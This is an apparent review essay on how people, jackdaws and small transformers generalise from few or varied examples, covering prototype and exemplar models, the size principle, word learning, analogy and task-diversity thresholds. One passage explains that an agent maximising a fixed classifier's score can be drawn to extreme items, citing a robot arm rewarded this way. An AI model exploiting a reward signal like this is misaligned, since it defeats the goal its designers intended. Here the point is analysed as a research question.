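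The two groups did almost equally well on new patterns. Both classified 91% of the prototypes correctly, and on the most distorted new patterns the repeating group scored 73% and the other group 72%, compared with 33% for guessing. The only clear difference was on the old patterns, where the repeating group scored 91% and the other group 84%. Seventy more examples of each category therefore improved generalization no more than extra repetitions of the first five. The experiment doesn't show what would happen with only one or two examples, where a learner has much less chance of separating the prototype from the shifts.

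### Storing an average or storing every example

A prototype model assumes that people keep one average for each category and compare new items with it. An exemplar model assumes that they keep the individual examples. Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer proposed such a model in 1978, and Robert Nosofsky extended it in 1986. Houser, Resnick and Zeithamova (2024), in *Successful generalization of conceptual knowledge after training to remember specific events*, set out both models in the same mathematical form. If x is the new item, its similarity to category A is

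exp(−c·|x − average of A|) in the prototype model, and

Σ exp(−c·|x − y|) in the exemplar model,

where the sum runs over every stored example y of A. The number c sets how quickly similarity falls off with distance. For items with several features, each feature also gets a weight for how much attention the person pays to it. Both models then turn similarities into a choice in the same way. The probability of answering A is the item's similarity to A divided by its total similarity to A and B.

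Suppose items differ only in length, c is 1, category B has examples at 11, 12 and 13, and the new item is at 8.5. If A's examples are at 4, 5 and 6, the new item is equally far from both groups, and both models give A a probability of 0.50. If A's examples are instead at 2, 5 and 8, their average is still 5, so the prototype model still gives 0.50. In the exemplar model, the stored example at 8 is half a unit from the new item and has a similarity of 0.61 to it. The total similarity is 0.64 for A and 0.12 for B, so the probability of A is 0.84.

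| A's stored examples | Prototype model | Exemplar model |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 5, 6 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

A learner can therefore store every instance and still generalize, and diverse examples can make it generalize further. A high c, rather than a good memory, makes a learner copy. If c is 5, the example at 8 contributes only 0.08, and a learner allowed to answer "neither" probably would.

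The last row of the table conflicts with the size principle, under which more examples within a narrow range make a learner less willing to go beyond it. In the exemplar model, more examples make the learner more willing to do so, because each additional example of A adds to A's total.

An exemplar model can even reproduce the advantage of an unseen prototype. Houser and colleagues used cartoon animals with eight features, each with two versions, such as clawed or webbed feet. The prototypes of the two categories differed in all eight features. Each category had four training animals, each of which differed from its prototype in two features.

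Suppose the four animals each differ from the prototype in a different pair of features, the other category uses the same pairs, and every mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.7. The unseen prototype differs from each of the four stored animals in two features, so its similarity to its category is 4 × 0.7², or 1.96. An old animal matches itself perfectly but differs from the other three in four features, so its similarity is 1 + 3 × 0.7⁴, or 1.72. The old animal is also more similar to the wrong category, at 0.78 against 0.47 for the prototype. The model therefore classifies the prototype correctly with probability 0.81 and the old animal with probability 0.69, without computing an average.

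### Which of the two do people use?

Prototype and exemplar models both predict good performance on the prototype, so researchers have looked for finer differences. *Distinguishing Prototype-Based and Exemplar-Based Processes in Dot-Pattern Category Learning* argues for the prototype model based on how quickly people's acceptance drops as patterns get further from the prototype. The training patterns surround the prototype, so moving a new pattern away from it brings the new pattern closer to some training patterns and further from others. Acceptance should therefore drop gradually if people compare the new pattern with all the training patterns, and steeply if they compare it only with the prototype.

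Homa and colleagues raised another difficulty for exemplar models in 2019. After training on patterns that never repeated, people classified new patterns accurately but couldn't tell which patterns they had seen before. If they had stored every pattern, as exemplar models assume, they should have recognized some of them. Hu and Nosofsky responded with an exemplar model of the same kind of training. Such an account could work because a pattern seen once leaves only one weak trace among dozens for its category. When the pattern appears again, its match to that trace may add little to its total similarity to the stored patterns, which is already high for any member of the category.

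Houser and colleagues fitted both models to each person's answers. In their first experiment, 71 students had to remember which of eight background scenes went with each of eight cartoon animals. Four scenes were mountains and four were forests, matching the animals' two categories, but nobody told the students about the categories. After 200 training trials, they took a surprise test in which they guessed whether animals, most of them new, lived in mountains or forests. They generalized about as well as people who had learned the categories through ordinary feedback. In both groups the prototype model fitted most people's answers better, although somewhat more of those who had memorized scenes relied on specific examples.

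Chen, Hawkins and colleagues (2026), in *From cognitive abstraction to adaptive behavior*, expected autistic adolescents to rely on specific examples, because some theories hold that autistic perception favors local detail. They gave 64 autistic adolescents a similar task with eight training animals and tested them twice, nine months apart. Most relied on prototypes both times. A smaller group generalized without consistently using either prototypes or specific examples, and a few never learned the categories. The study had no comparison group of non-autistic adolescents, so it can't show whether autistic people differ from others in how they learn categories.

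People may well store both prototypes and exemplars. The brain-scanning experiment with dot patterns found signs of both. Wu, Meder and Schulz (2024), in *Unifying Principles of Generalization*, describe a wider move towards hybrid theories that combine explicit rules with similarity to past cases, often using Bayesian inference. The choice between prototype and exemplar models matters less for the question of copying than it first appears to, because both can generalize well and both fail if c is too high.

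### Evidence that diversity helps

Raviv and colleagues make the broadest case for varied examples in a review that, according to the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, brings together more than 150 studies on subjects from tennis serves to face recognition. In a figure caption carried by Newswise, Raviv uses rotated, recolored and partly covered pictures of a fox to make the same point as the trays of different colors.

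*The Transfer of Object Learning after Training with Multiple Exemplars* (Baeck, Maes and colleagues, 2016) tested the effect of varied examples while keeping the amount of practice equal. The researchers trained 44 people for three days to recognize everyday objects, such as umbrellas, in faint pictures flashed for about a tenth of a second. For one set of 20 objects, each person saw the same picture of each object four times per run. For another set of 20, they saw four different pictures of each object, each once per run. On the fourth day, the researchers measured how long a picture had to stay on the screen for people to recognize the object.

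People who trained on a single picture of an umbrella recognized that picture faster than a new one. With four training pictures, this gap disappeared. The difference between the two conditions was statistically significant, even under the stricter threshold the researchers used because they had added participants partway through.

But the gap may have closed either because people did better on the new pictures or because they did worse on the old ones, which they had seen a quarter as often. Overall, people did slightly better on the objects with one training picture, but the difference was not statistically significant. The effects were also tiny. Three days of training shortened the viewing time people needed by around 8 milliseconds, less than the 10-millisecond steps in which the display could change. People recognized new pictures of trained objects no better than pictures of untrained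 objects, so much of what they learned was probably a general skill at recognizing faint, brief pictures rather than better knowledge of particular objects, such as umbrellas.

### Experiments where it did not help

In 2024 Hu and Nosofsky returned to the dot patterns and gave every group the same number of training trials. They assigned 304 students to train on low, medium, high or mixed distortions, with 270 different patterns for each student. Everyone then took the same kind of test. Gorman gives the following percentages of correct answers:

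| Distortion in training | Old patterns | Prototypes | New, low distortion | New, medium distortion | New, high distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86 | 93 | 87 | 77 | 64 |
| Medium | 70 | 79 | 75 | 69 | 63 |
| Mixed | 70 | 81 | 76 | 70 | 59 |
| High | 53 | 64 | 64 | 59 | 51 |

Students trained on low distortions did best in every column, although the medium group nearly matched them on the most distorted new patterns. Students trained on high distortions did worst even on new patterns of the kind they had practiced. In an unpublished pilot with 146 students, which repeated 27 training patterns ten times each, the low-distortion group also did better on highly distorted new patterns, scoring 53% compared with 40% for the high-distortion group.

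Teachers of foreign speech sounds have had learners practice with several talkers since the early 1990s. This became standard after early studies of Japanese learners of English, who often struggle to tell "r" from "l". The studies trained them on pairs of words that differ only in that sound, such as "right" and "light". The results suggested that learners who practiced with several talkers could understand new talkers, while those who practiced with one talker improved mainly on that talker.

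*Does high variability training improve the learning of non-native phoneme contrasts* (Brekelmans, 2022) describes a large replication with 166 listeners. Listeners improved equally during training whether they heard one talker or several. The evidence on whether hearing several talkers helped them understand new ones was ambiguous. Any benefit must be much smaller than previously thought, since a sample of this size could not detect it. FORRT's *Training Japanese listeners to identify English /r/ and /l/*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records the outcome as "mixed", which is fairer than calling it a failure because the speech training itself worked. In other experiments, there was substantial evidence that varied talkers did not help adults generalize when learning the tones of an unfamiliar language, and 11-year-olds generalized no better after hearing many talkers than after hearing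 one.

Animal studies help show how much these findings depend on language or schooling. In *Jackdaws form categorical prototypes based on experience with category exemplars*, Apostel, Hahn and Rose (2023) trained two jackdaws to sort pictures of eight colored balls. Each bird completed more than 100 sessions, with new categories in every session. In some sessions the birds saw the prototypes first and then patterns that differed from them more and more. In others they saw the full range of these patterns from the start but never the prototypes.

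Variety slowed the birds over the first 100 trials, but the difference was gone by the end of the session. It improved generalization slightly in one bird and not at all in the other. In both kinds of session, the birds did worse on patterns further from the prototype, and they did no better on patterns they had seen before than on new ones. The researchers concluded that the birds had formed a prototype even when they had not seen one.

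The researchers also advised against ruling out that the birds had stored exemplars. The birds' first sessions presented the prototypes, which may have taught them to look for one, and the researchers could not fit formal models to patterns this complex. Their check for exemplar storage was also crude, because it counted how many earlier patterns were at the same distance from the prototype but did not measure how similar the patterns were to each other.

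### Why the results differ

Dot patterns contain no misleading features for varied examples to rule out. The experimenter shifts the dots at random, so the low distortions have only the prototype in common, and bigger shifts only make it harder to see. Photographs of a cup on a red tray do contain misleading features, because the tray and its color appear in every one. A speech course with one talker has the same problem, because the voice never changes, so using several talkers should help. The weak results in speech training are therefore more surprising than those with dots.

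The exemplar model suggests a further reason. In this model, variety helps only if it brings some stored example closer to the test items. On the line of lengths, spreading out A's examples put one at 8, close to the test item at 8.5. But a pattern of nine dots has 18 coordinates, so random shifts can go in many more directions. In that many dimensions, two random directions are usually close to a right angle. By Pythagoras' theorem, a test pattern 2 units from the prototype is then about 2.2 units from a training pattern that is 1 unit from the prototype, and about 2.8 units from one that is 2 units away. Training patterns near the prototype are therefore closer even to the outlying test patterns. A basic exemplar model reproduces the main pattern in Hu and Nosofsky's 2024 results.

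With fewer dimensions, diverse examples can cover the area where the test items fall. In one experiment, 73 students learned to sort flowers that differed in stem height and head size. Half learned a category whose members were close together, and the other half learned one with the same center but more spread. Both groups had equal practice, and in the test they could also answer "neither". The students who learned the diverse category made more errors on it in training (10%, compared with 6% for the other group), but they accepted 66% of new flowers beyond the edge of the examples, compared with 50%. They also wrongly remembered having seen such flowers half the time, compared with 22% in the other group.

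The diverse examples were closer to these flowers, but that explained only part of the difference. The students who learned the diverse category also behaved as if c were lower, meaning that two flowers had to differ more before the students treated them as different. A simple projectile-launching task gave a similar result. People who had practiced under varied conditions transferred their skill better, and a similarity model could account for this only on the assumption that varied practice had broadened their generalization.

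Wider generalization isn't always better. The experimenter decided which flowers beyond the edge belonged to the category, and the examples didn't show which ones did. A learner with a low c would accept more blue trays, but also more cups beside the tray.

The amount of practice matters too. Posner and Keele let people practice until they had learned the training patterns, which gives more practice to a group with harder patterns. Hu and Nosofsky stopped everyone after 270 trials, when the high-distortion group could classify only 53% of its training patterns. Their experiment shows that low distortions work better for a fixed amount of practice. It is weaker evidence against the claim in Raviv and colleagues' review that variety eventually helps, because the high-distortion group may still have been in the difficult early stage. Hu and Nosofsky also suggested that variety could help with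 more complex categories than those built around a single prototype. Rock types may be one example. In *Tests of an exemplar-memory model of classification learning*, Nosofsky, Sanders and McDaniel taught novices to sort pictures of rocks into scientific categories, using different selections of training pictures.

In *Anticipated variability increases generalization of predictive learning*, Ram, Grinfeld and Liberman (2024) found that people who learned from the same examples generalized more broadly when they expected new cases to vary more. This held whether they expected more variation because they were told to or because they thought they would use what they had learned in the more distant future.

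The timing of examples can change which shared features people rely on. Vlach and Kalish (2014), in *Temporal dynamics of categorization*, showed made-up creatures with names such as "wug" to 149 students. Two features of the wugs, such as the head and hands, appeared in quick succession. Two others, such as the body and ears, appeared the same number of times but with other creatures in between. The students then chose which of three new creatures was a wug. Immediately after learning, they tended to choose the one with the features they had seen in quick succession. After a delay of a few minutes, they tended to choose the one with the spaced features, as long as they still remembered them. Both pairs of features fitted the examples equally well, so the order of presentation acted as a kind of inductive bias.

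### From a category to a goal

All these experiments measure how learners label items that someone else has picked. The students sorted patterns for course credit and the jackdaws sorted them for food, and neither had a reason to want more members of a category to exist. A learner whose goal is a category has to find or make members of it, and a rule that sorts well can be a poor guide to what to make.

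In the line of lengths, A's examples are at 2, 5 and 8, and B's are at 11, 12 and 13. The exemplar model puts an item at 5 into A with probability 0.997 and an item at 2 with probability 0.9998. The probability at −100 is exactly the same as at 2, because moving further left reduces the similarity to both categories in the same proportion. This is harmless in a sorting test that never includes −100, but an agent trying to maximize this probability would do as well at −100 as at 2, and better at either than in the middle of the category. The robot arm that learned to push a mug onto a coaster had the same problem when its reward came from a classifier trained once, before practice began.

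Allowing the answer "neither" would fix this case, since an item at −100 resembles nothing the learner has stored. But most dot-pattern experiments don't offer that answer. Students must pick one of three categories even when a pattern seems unlike anything in training, so the experiment can't show whether they think the pattern belongs to any of them.

Some experiments also involve choosing actions. Wu and colleagues connect theories of function learning, in which people predict a quantity instead of a label, with reinforcement learning, where the quantity is how rewarding an option will be. For example, a diner can use past meals to guess how much they will enjoy a new dish, then decide whether to order it or a favorite. The choice depends on how good they expect the dish to be and on how uncertain they are, since they can learn more by trying an uncertain option. People's choices therefore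 reveal how they generalize. But because the experimenter decides what earns a reward in the laboratory, the choices show which options people expect to be rewarding, not whether they have come to want those options for their own sake.

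## Experiments on people inferring a meaning, a solution or a goal from a few examples

People who sort dot patterns or invented creatures can use little of what they already know. In ordinary life, a child who hears a new word for a dog already knows something about dogs and animals, and the adult who says the word has usually chosen that dog for a reason. Psychologists have studied how people use this kind of information to learn a word, a way of solving a problem or the goal of someone's actions, often from three examples or fewer.

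### One Dalmatian or three

Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, tested whether people follow the size principle when they learn words. They told 22 students that a puppet spoke another language and needed help finding the objects he wanted. The students saw one or three photographs labelled with a made-up name, such as "fep", and then picked out the other feps from a grid of 24 photographs of animals, vegetables and vehicles. The animals in the grid were two Dalmatians, two other dogs and four animals that were not dogs, and the vegetables and vehicles were chosen in the same way.

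After seeing one Dalmatian (or one green pepper, or one yellow truck), the students chose 96% of the closest matches, such as other Dalmatians, and 76% of the next closest, such as other dogs. After seeing three Dalmatians, they still chose 95% of the closest matches, but only 16% of the next closest. After seeing three different dogs, they chose 91% of the next closest. When the examples were a Dalmatian, a toucan and a pig, the students extended the word to nearly all the animals.

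The size principle predicts the narrowing after three Dalmatians. Psychologists call this narrowing the suspicious-coincidence effect, because three Dalmatians in a row would be an odd coincidence if the word covered all dogs.

Xu and Tenenbaum also separated the number of examples from the number of times a word was heard, in an experiment with 36 children aged three and four. All the children heard the word three times. For some, the experimenter picked up a single toy three times and named it each time. Others saw three toys of the same variety, each named once. The first group extended the word to 40% of the toys at the next level up (other dogs, for example), and the second group to only 6%. The children were responding to how many different things had the name, not just to how often they heard it.

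### Examples shown one after another

Spencer, Perone and colleagues (2011) suspected that the effect had less to do with coincidences than with seeing the pictures side by side. Someone looking at three green peppers together may notice that they all have a dark patch near the stem, and then look for that patch on the other peppers. The researchers first repeated the original experiment with 19 adults and got a similar result. They then showed another 20 adults the three pictures one at a time, for a second each, in a repeating loop. A third group of 19 saw six pictures the same way, which should have made the coincidence much more suspicious.

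| How the similar examples appeared | Next-closest matches chosen after one example | After several similar examples |
|---|---|---|
| Three together | 48% | 11% |
| Three, one after another | 31% | 53% |
| Six, one after another | 40% | 52% |

With three pictures in a loop, the effect reversed. With six, the difference was not statistically significant, and it did not resemble the sharp narrowing that the size principle predicts.

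The order of the tasks had also changed. Xu and Tenenbaum's students always did the one-example tasks first, whereas the people who saw pictures in a loop began with the three or six similar examples. Lewis and Frank (2018), in *Still Suspicious*, ran 12 online experiments with 50 people each to find out which change mattered. When the single example came first, people interpreted the word much more narrowly after three examples than after one, whether the pictures appeared together or in turn. This difference exceeded one standard deviation in every experiment with that order. When the three examples came first, the effect disappeared for pictures shown together and reversed slightly for pictures shown in turn.

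Answers about the single example changed most. People who had already seen three Dalmatians were reluctant to extend the word for a lone Dalmatian to other dogs. Lewis and Frank suggest that they treated it as a fourth example of the same thing. This is plausible, but if it were right, giving the lone Dalmatian a new name should have started a new count, and the new name made no difference. Spencer and colleagues' own supplementary experiments fit the explanation based on order. When the three examples were shown together but before the single one, the figures were 25% after one example and 17% after three in one experiment, and 16% and 11% in the other, so most of the original gap had gone.

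The timing of examples still seems to matter somewhat. Caplan (2025), in *Word learning as category formation*, reanalyzed Lewis and Frank's data using only the tasks each person did first. People generalized less when they saw more examples, and more when they saw the examples one after another. Caplan found no sign that either effect depended on the other. By the second set of tasks, people gave narrow answers whatever they saw. Caplan argues that people form one guess from what is in front of them and adjust it as they go, instead of weighing every possible meaning against all the examples.

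*Learning Words in Space and Time*, by Jenkins, Samuelson and colleagues, simulates interacting groups of neurons and reproduces both the original narrowing effect and its reversal. Xu and Tenenbaum's model can't produce a reversal, even with a sampling assumption that switches off the size principle. But the experiments that found the reversal always showed the several similar examples first, so the simulation's better fit is weaker evidence about timing than it seems. The narrowing has held up well in people who start with a single example.

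### Two stories with the same solution

A doctor wants to destroy a stomach tumor with rays, but rays strong enough to destroy the tumor would also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through. The doctor can solve this by aiming several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumor. Only about 10% of people think of this solution without help.

In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) had people read a story about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers down several roads at once. The readers then had to work out how a doctor could destroy a tumor with rays without harming the healthy tissue around it. They could often use the story to solve the doctor's problem when told to, but without that hint many failed to see the connection.

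In *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, Gick and Holyoak (1983) tried to make the single story more useful by having people summarize it, or by adding a statement of the principle or a diagram. None of this helped much. People did better when they also read a second story and described how the two were alike. In the second story, a fire chief has a circle of people throw buckets of water at a blaze at the same time. The statements and diagrams also helped when people had two stories.

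Someone who reads only the first story has little reason to think the roads matter less than the small groups, or the fortress less than the simultaneous attack. Comparing the stories gives a reason, because the reader matches the soldiers with the buckets and the fortress with the fire, keeps what the matched parts have in common and drops the rest. This leaves the idea of many small forces reaching one place from different sides at the same time. Psychologists call such an outline of a problem and its solution a schema. This schema fits rays as well as soldiers, despite their different appearance.

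Reading two stories is not enough if the reader never compares them. In *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) gave 77 students either both stories or one of them with an unrelated story. They asked half of each group to describe how their two stories were similar.

| What the students read and did | Found the solution before a hint | Before or after a hint |
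|---|---|---|
| Two matching stories, compared | 47% | 68% |
| Two matching stories, not compared | 16% | 74% |
| One matching and one unrelated story, compared | 16% | 53% |
| One matching and one unrelated story, not compared | 25% | 30% |

Each group had only 19 or 20 students, so 47% is nine people. Still, the second story seems to have helped students apply the idea once they had a hint, while comparison helped them notice on their own that it was relevant.

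Even that benefit seemed to disappear when people did another task in between. In the next experiment, 97 students read two matching stories and then spent half an hour on a questionnaire for a different study. Afterwards, only 11% of those who had compared the stories found the solution without a hint, about what one would expect from people who had read no story. A hint raised the figure to 71%, so most of them could still use the stories but hadn't thought of doing so.

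The same experiment also weakly tests diversity. Some students read two stories about soldiers, some read two about fires, and some read one of each. Reading one of each should have made it easier to see that the solution didn't depend on soldiers. Catrambone and Holyoak found no difference between the groups, but so few students solved the problem unprompted that the researchers could easily have missed a benefit.

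The researchers eventually got more students to make the connection unprompted, even after a week and a change of setting. This took three stories instead of two, detailed questions that directed students to the relevant parts, and a slight rewording of the doctor's problem to emphasize a feature it shared with the stories.

### When the examples share no single relation

A learner who keeps only what all the examples have in common is left with nothing if no feature appears in every example. Jung and Hummel (2015), in *Revisiting Wittgenstein's puzzle*, studied this problem with drawings of two invented species of bug. Four relations distinguished the species, such as whether the head was wider than the body and whether the wings were longer than the body. Every bug had three relations typical of its own species and one typical of the other, so no relation held for every bug in a species.

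People easily learn categories with this structure when the members share separate features, such as a color or the shape of a foot, but they have great trouble when the members share only relations. Jung and Hummel found that teaching people subspecies of the bugs first helped, since two of the four relations never varied within a subspecies. This worked only if people saw two bugs from the same subspecies at once. Showing such pairs without teaching the subspecies didn't help, so comparison helped only when people also learned names that told them which bugs to group.

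In an earlier experiment, Jung and Hummel used pictures of a circle and a square, in which one shape could be larger, darker, higher or in front. Some people had to say whether each picture belonged to category A or B, and others had to say which shape was "winning". Each picture had the same correct key in both tasks, yet the second group learned much faster. The question about winning suggested a feature that all members of a category shared, which was the shape that came out ahead on more of the relations. The first group could have used the same feature, but people seldom found it from the examples alone.

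### Which steps to copy

A child watching an adult use an unfamiliar toy has to decide which of the adult's actions are needed to reach the goal. Children often copy all of them. Horner and Whiten (2005) had three- and four-year-olds watch an adult take some unnecessary steps while getting a reward out of a puzzle box. The children copied these steps even when the box was transparent and they could see that the steps did nothing. Chimpanzees mostly skipped them when the box was transparent. Lyons, Young and Keil (2007) found that children kept copying unnecessary steps even after they had been trained to spot them and told to leave them out.

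If an adult always does the same things, a child can't tell from the outcomes which steps matter. In *Children's imitation of causal action sequences is influenced by statistical and pedagogical evidence*, Buchsbaum, Gopnik and colleagues (2011) had preschoolers watch an adult perform several different sequences of three actions on a toy that could play music. When the evidence suggested that only the later actions mattered, some children performed just those actions, though they had never seen anyone do that shorter sequence on its own. They left out a step that every successful demonstration had included, because the action at that step kept changing while the music still played.

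In a second experiment, the adult either acted as a teacher who knew the toy or claimed not to know how it worked. The children saw the same actions and results in both cases, but they were more likely to copy the whole sequence from the teacher. This is reasonable, because someone who knew the first step was useless would probably have left it out. However, Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011), in *The double-edged sword of pedagogy*, found that preschoolers whom an adult had deliberately taught one use of a toy explored it less and discovered fewer of its other uses.

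Copying is hard to interpret in these studies. A child who repeats a needless step may believe that the toy requires it, or may want to do things the way the adult does. In the second case, the child understands how the toy works but thinks the goal is to do it the adult's way. A test in which the needless step took extra time or effort would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Similar and diverse evidence

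In *Category-Based Induction*, Osherson, Smith and colleagues (1990) found a diversity effect. If people learn that hippos and hamsters share an unfamiliar property, such as a substance in their blood, they consider this better evidence that all mammals have the property than if the animals had been hippos and rhinos.

They explained it partly by coverage, which is the average similarity between each member of the category and the example most similar to it. Suppose the only mammals are hippos, rhinos, hamsters and mice. Hippos and rhinos have a similarity of 0.8, as do hamsters and mice, and all other pairs have a similarity of 0.2. The coverage of hippos and rhinos is then (1 + 1 + 0.2 + 0.2)/4, or 0.6, while the coverage of hippos and hamsters is (1 + 0.8 + 1 + 0.8)/4, or 0.9. As in the exemplar model, diverse examples help because more of the new cases are close to one of them.

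In *The diversity effect in inductive reasoning depends on sampling assumptions*, Hayes, Navarro and colleagues (2019) led some people to believe that a helpful person had chosen the animals used as evidence, and others that the animals had been selected at random. Random here means without regard to the property, unlike the random draws from the goal category that produce the size principle. The diversity effect was robust when people thought the animals had been chosen to be helpful, and weaker when they thought the selection was random. Coverage alone can't explain this difference, because it depends only on which animals are in the evidence, not on how they were selected.

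Most of the change came from the similar animals. A helpful person who knew that all mammals had the property would be unlikely to pick a hippo and a rhino as examples, so people concluded that the property probably belonged only to animals of that sort. If the pair came up by chance, people had less reason to limit the conclusion. Much of the diversity effect may therefore be the suspicious-coincidence effect, in which similar examples count against a broad conclusion and diverse ones do not.

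### Prior concepts and a model of the teacher

The size principle alone cannot explain why adults extended a word from one Dalmatian to 76% of other dogs. The earlier calculation, which used equal priors, gave only 23%. If the learner instead starts out considering "dogs" 12.5 times as plausible as either "Dalmatians" or "animals", because people usually name things at that level, the calculation gives 76% after one Dalmatian and 16% after three, exactly the students' figures. For the children who saw one toy named three times, a ratio of 2.5 gives 40% after one example and 4% after three, compared with actual figures of 40% and 6%.

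The close match is partly luck, since the category sizes are invented. The calculation also predicts fewer extensions to animals other than dogs than either group made. But it shows how a learner can start with a strong expectation about what words mean and still abandon it after three examples. Xu and Tenenbaum suggest that adults acquire the stronger expectation through long experience with words. More knowledge doesn't always make people more sensitive to coincidences, though. Jenkins and colleagues mention earlier work in which children who knew less showed a stronger suspicious-coincidence effect than those who knew more.

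Xu and Tenenbaum's model also depended on what people already knew. They built its list of candidate categories by asking each student to rate the similarity of 403 pairs of objects, then grouping the objects rated most alike. A network that starts from pixels has no such list. Because the model was given its categories, it explains how people choose among categories they already find natural, but not how they came to find them natural.

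People can also work out what a speaker means by thinking about why the speaker said it. In a study by Carey and Bartlett (1978) that Xu and Tenenbaum describe, an adult pointed children to a blue tray and an olive green one and asked for "the chromium tray, not the blue one". Many children learned from one or two such requests that "chromium" was the color, and about half still remembered which object the word went with five weeks later. From the olive tray alone, the children could have taken the word to mean a shape, a material or a kind of tray, but they could infer from the adult's mention of blue that it meant a color.

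In another experiment from 2007, which Spencer and colleagues describe, Xu and Tenenbaum varied who chose the examples. People generalized a word more broadly when they had picked the similar examples themselves than when a knowledgeable teacher had. Their own picks gave them no evidence of how far the word extended, but they could infer a narrower meaning from the teacher's picks because the teacher could have chosen different examples. An ordinary success classifier doesn't take into account who chose its examples.

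## Small neural networks trained on a controlled number of tasks

Unlike people, small neural networks trained from scratch start with no earlier knowledge. Researchers can therefore choose exactly how many different tasks a network learns from, then test whether it memorized those tasks or learned the general rule.

These experiments use transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer reads a sequence and predicts what comes next. After training, it can often learn a new task from a few examples in the sequence, without any change to its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Researchers call this in-context learning.

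The network sees a few examples of a single task within each sequence, and many tasks over the course of training. These tasks are themselves examples of a wider class. The number of different tasks is called the task diversity. The question is how much task diversity the network needs to handle any task in the class, including tasks it has never seen.

### Memorizing and generalizing predictors

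Much of this research builds on an experiment by Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. They trained transformers on linear regression, where an output is a weighted sum of inputs and the learner has to work out the weights. Each task was a list w of eight weights, drawn at random from a normal distribution. Each input x was a list of eight random numbers, and its output y was the sum of those numbers weighted by w, plus some noise. The network saw up to 16 of these pairs in sequence, all from the same task, and had to predict each y from its x and the pairs before it.

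The researchers drew a fixed set of tasks from a normal distribution before training, and every training sequence used one of them. The inputs and noise were new each time, so the network could not succeed by memorizing sequences, though it could memorize the tasks. After training, they tested it on new tasks from the same distribution.

A memorizing predictor assumes that the current task is one of those in the training set. It checks how well each of them fits the pairs so far, then averages them, giving task wᵢ a weight proportional to

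exp(−Σ(yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / 2σ²)

where the sum runs over the pairs so far and σ² is the variance of the noise (0.25 in the main experiments). Raventós and colleagues call this the discrete estimator. A generalizing predictor assumes only that the task came from the normal distribution. Its best estimate of the task is then given by ridge regression:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

Here X contains the inputs so far, y contains the outputs, and I is the identity matrix. This is ordinary line fitting with the weights pulled towards zero, and the pull weakens as input-output pairs accumulate.

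With one input instead of eight, a task is just a slope. The table shows what the two predictors estimate when the training tasks have slopes of 1 and −1, every input is 1, and the noise happens to be zero.

| Pairs in the sequence | Memorizing predictor | Generalizing predictor |
|---|---|---|
| One pair from slope 1 (seen in training) | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| One pair from slope 2 (new) | 1.00 | 1.60 |
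| Four pairs from slope 2 (new) | 1.00 | 1.88 |

The memorizing predictor does better on the slope from its list. On the new slope, its estimate stays at 1 no matter how many pairs it is given, because 1 is the closest slope on the list.

All the training sequences come from the fixed set of tasks, so the memorizing predictor has the lowest possible training error. Unlike the photographs of the red tray, which several goals fitted equally well, these examples favor copying. A network that generalizes does so because of its inductive bias, and its training error is slightly higher as a result.

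### The task diversity threshold

Raventós and colleagues' main network had eight layers and trained on 128 million sequences. With up to 64 tasks, it behaved like the memorizing predictor and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. At 32,768 tasks, it did as well as ridge regression even on new tasks halfway between two training tasks. The memorizing predictor still did much worse on new tasks with the same 32,768 tasks on its list.

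This change looked gradual until the researchers varied the amount of data per task. They doubled and then quadrupled the number of sequences at each training step while keeping the set of tasks the same. With up to 2^14 (16,384) tasks, the extra data generally made the network a better memorizer, as expected. With 2^15 or more, it brought the network closer to ridge regression, even though a lower training error was possible. The threshold therefore lay between 2^14 and 2^15 tasks, and it stayed there when the researchers trained for more steps instead of using more sequences per step.

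By that point the network had seen each task in thousands of different sequences, so too little data per task does not explain why it failed to learn the rule below the threshold. The same extra data can move a learner towards copying or learning the rule, depending on how diverse the collection already is.

Imprecise memory of so many tasks can't fully explain why the network generalized. To test this explanation, the researchers blurred each task on the memorizing predictor's list and chose the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks. The network still did better than the predictor with the blurred list.

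Several changes moved the threshold:

- Stronger weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, lowered it but also made the predictions less accurate.
- A smaller transformer with four layers had a threshold between 2^11 and 2^12 tasks. Making this network wider or deeper raised its threshold, although widening the main network made no difference.
- Increasing the number of inputs from 8 to 16 and then 32 raised the threshold from about 2^14 to 2^15 and then 2^16.

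The last result is encouraging because the number of tasks a memorizer needs to cover all the possibilities grows exponentially with the number of inputs, whereas the network's threshold only doubled each time. The result for network size is less encouraging, because a larger network may need more diverse training than a small one before it generalizes.

### Better fit against greater complexity

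Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* that simplicity can lead a network to settle on a rule that fits its training data slightly worse than a more complex one. They trained small transformers on between 4 and 4,096 tasks in each of three settings: linear regression, labeling items, and predicting the next ball drawn from an urn. In the urn setting, a memorizing predictor estimates which of the training urns the balls are coming from. A generalizing predictor counts how often each color has come up and adds one to every count, in case a color hasn't appeared yet.

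After a short initial period, the networks' predictions were close to those of one of these two predictors or fell between them. Networks trained on few tasks memorized, and those trained on many generalized. Networks trained on an intermediate number generalized at first and memorized later, which researchers call transient generalization.

Wurgaft and colleagues model training as a Bayesian learner that weighs the memorizing predictor M against the generalizing predictor G. After N training steps on D tasks, the log odds of memorizing are

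η(N, D) = γN^(1−α)ΔL(D) − ΔK(D)^β

The first term is the evidence for memorizing. ΔL(D) is the average loss (the prediction error) of G on the training sequences minus that of M, so it measures how much better M fits. N^(1−α) is a reduced count of the training steps, because a network learns less from each step than an ideal learner would. The number α, between 0 and 1, determines the size of the reduction, and the constant γ sets the scale.

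The second term is the penalty for complexity. The researchers estimated the complexities of the two predictors, K_M(D) and K_G(D), by compressing each predictor's program and any data it needs, then counting the bits. M's complexity grows with D because M needs a table of all D tasks, which G does not. The exponent β sets how heavily complexity counts, and ΔK(D)^β is shorthand for log 2 × (K_M(D)^β − K_G(D)^β).

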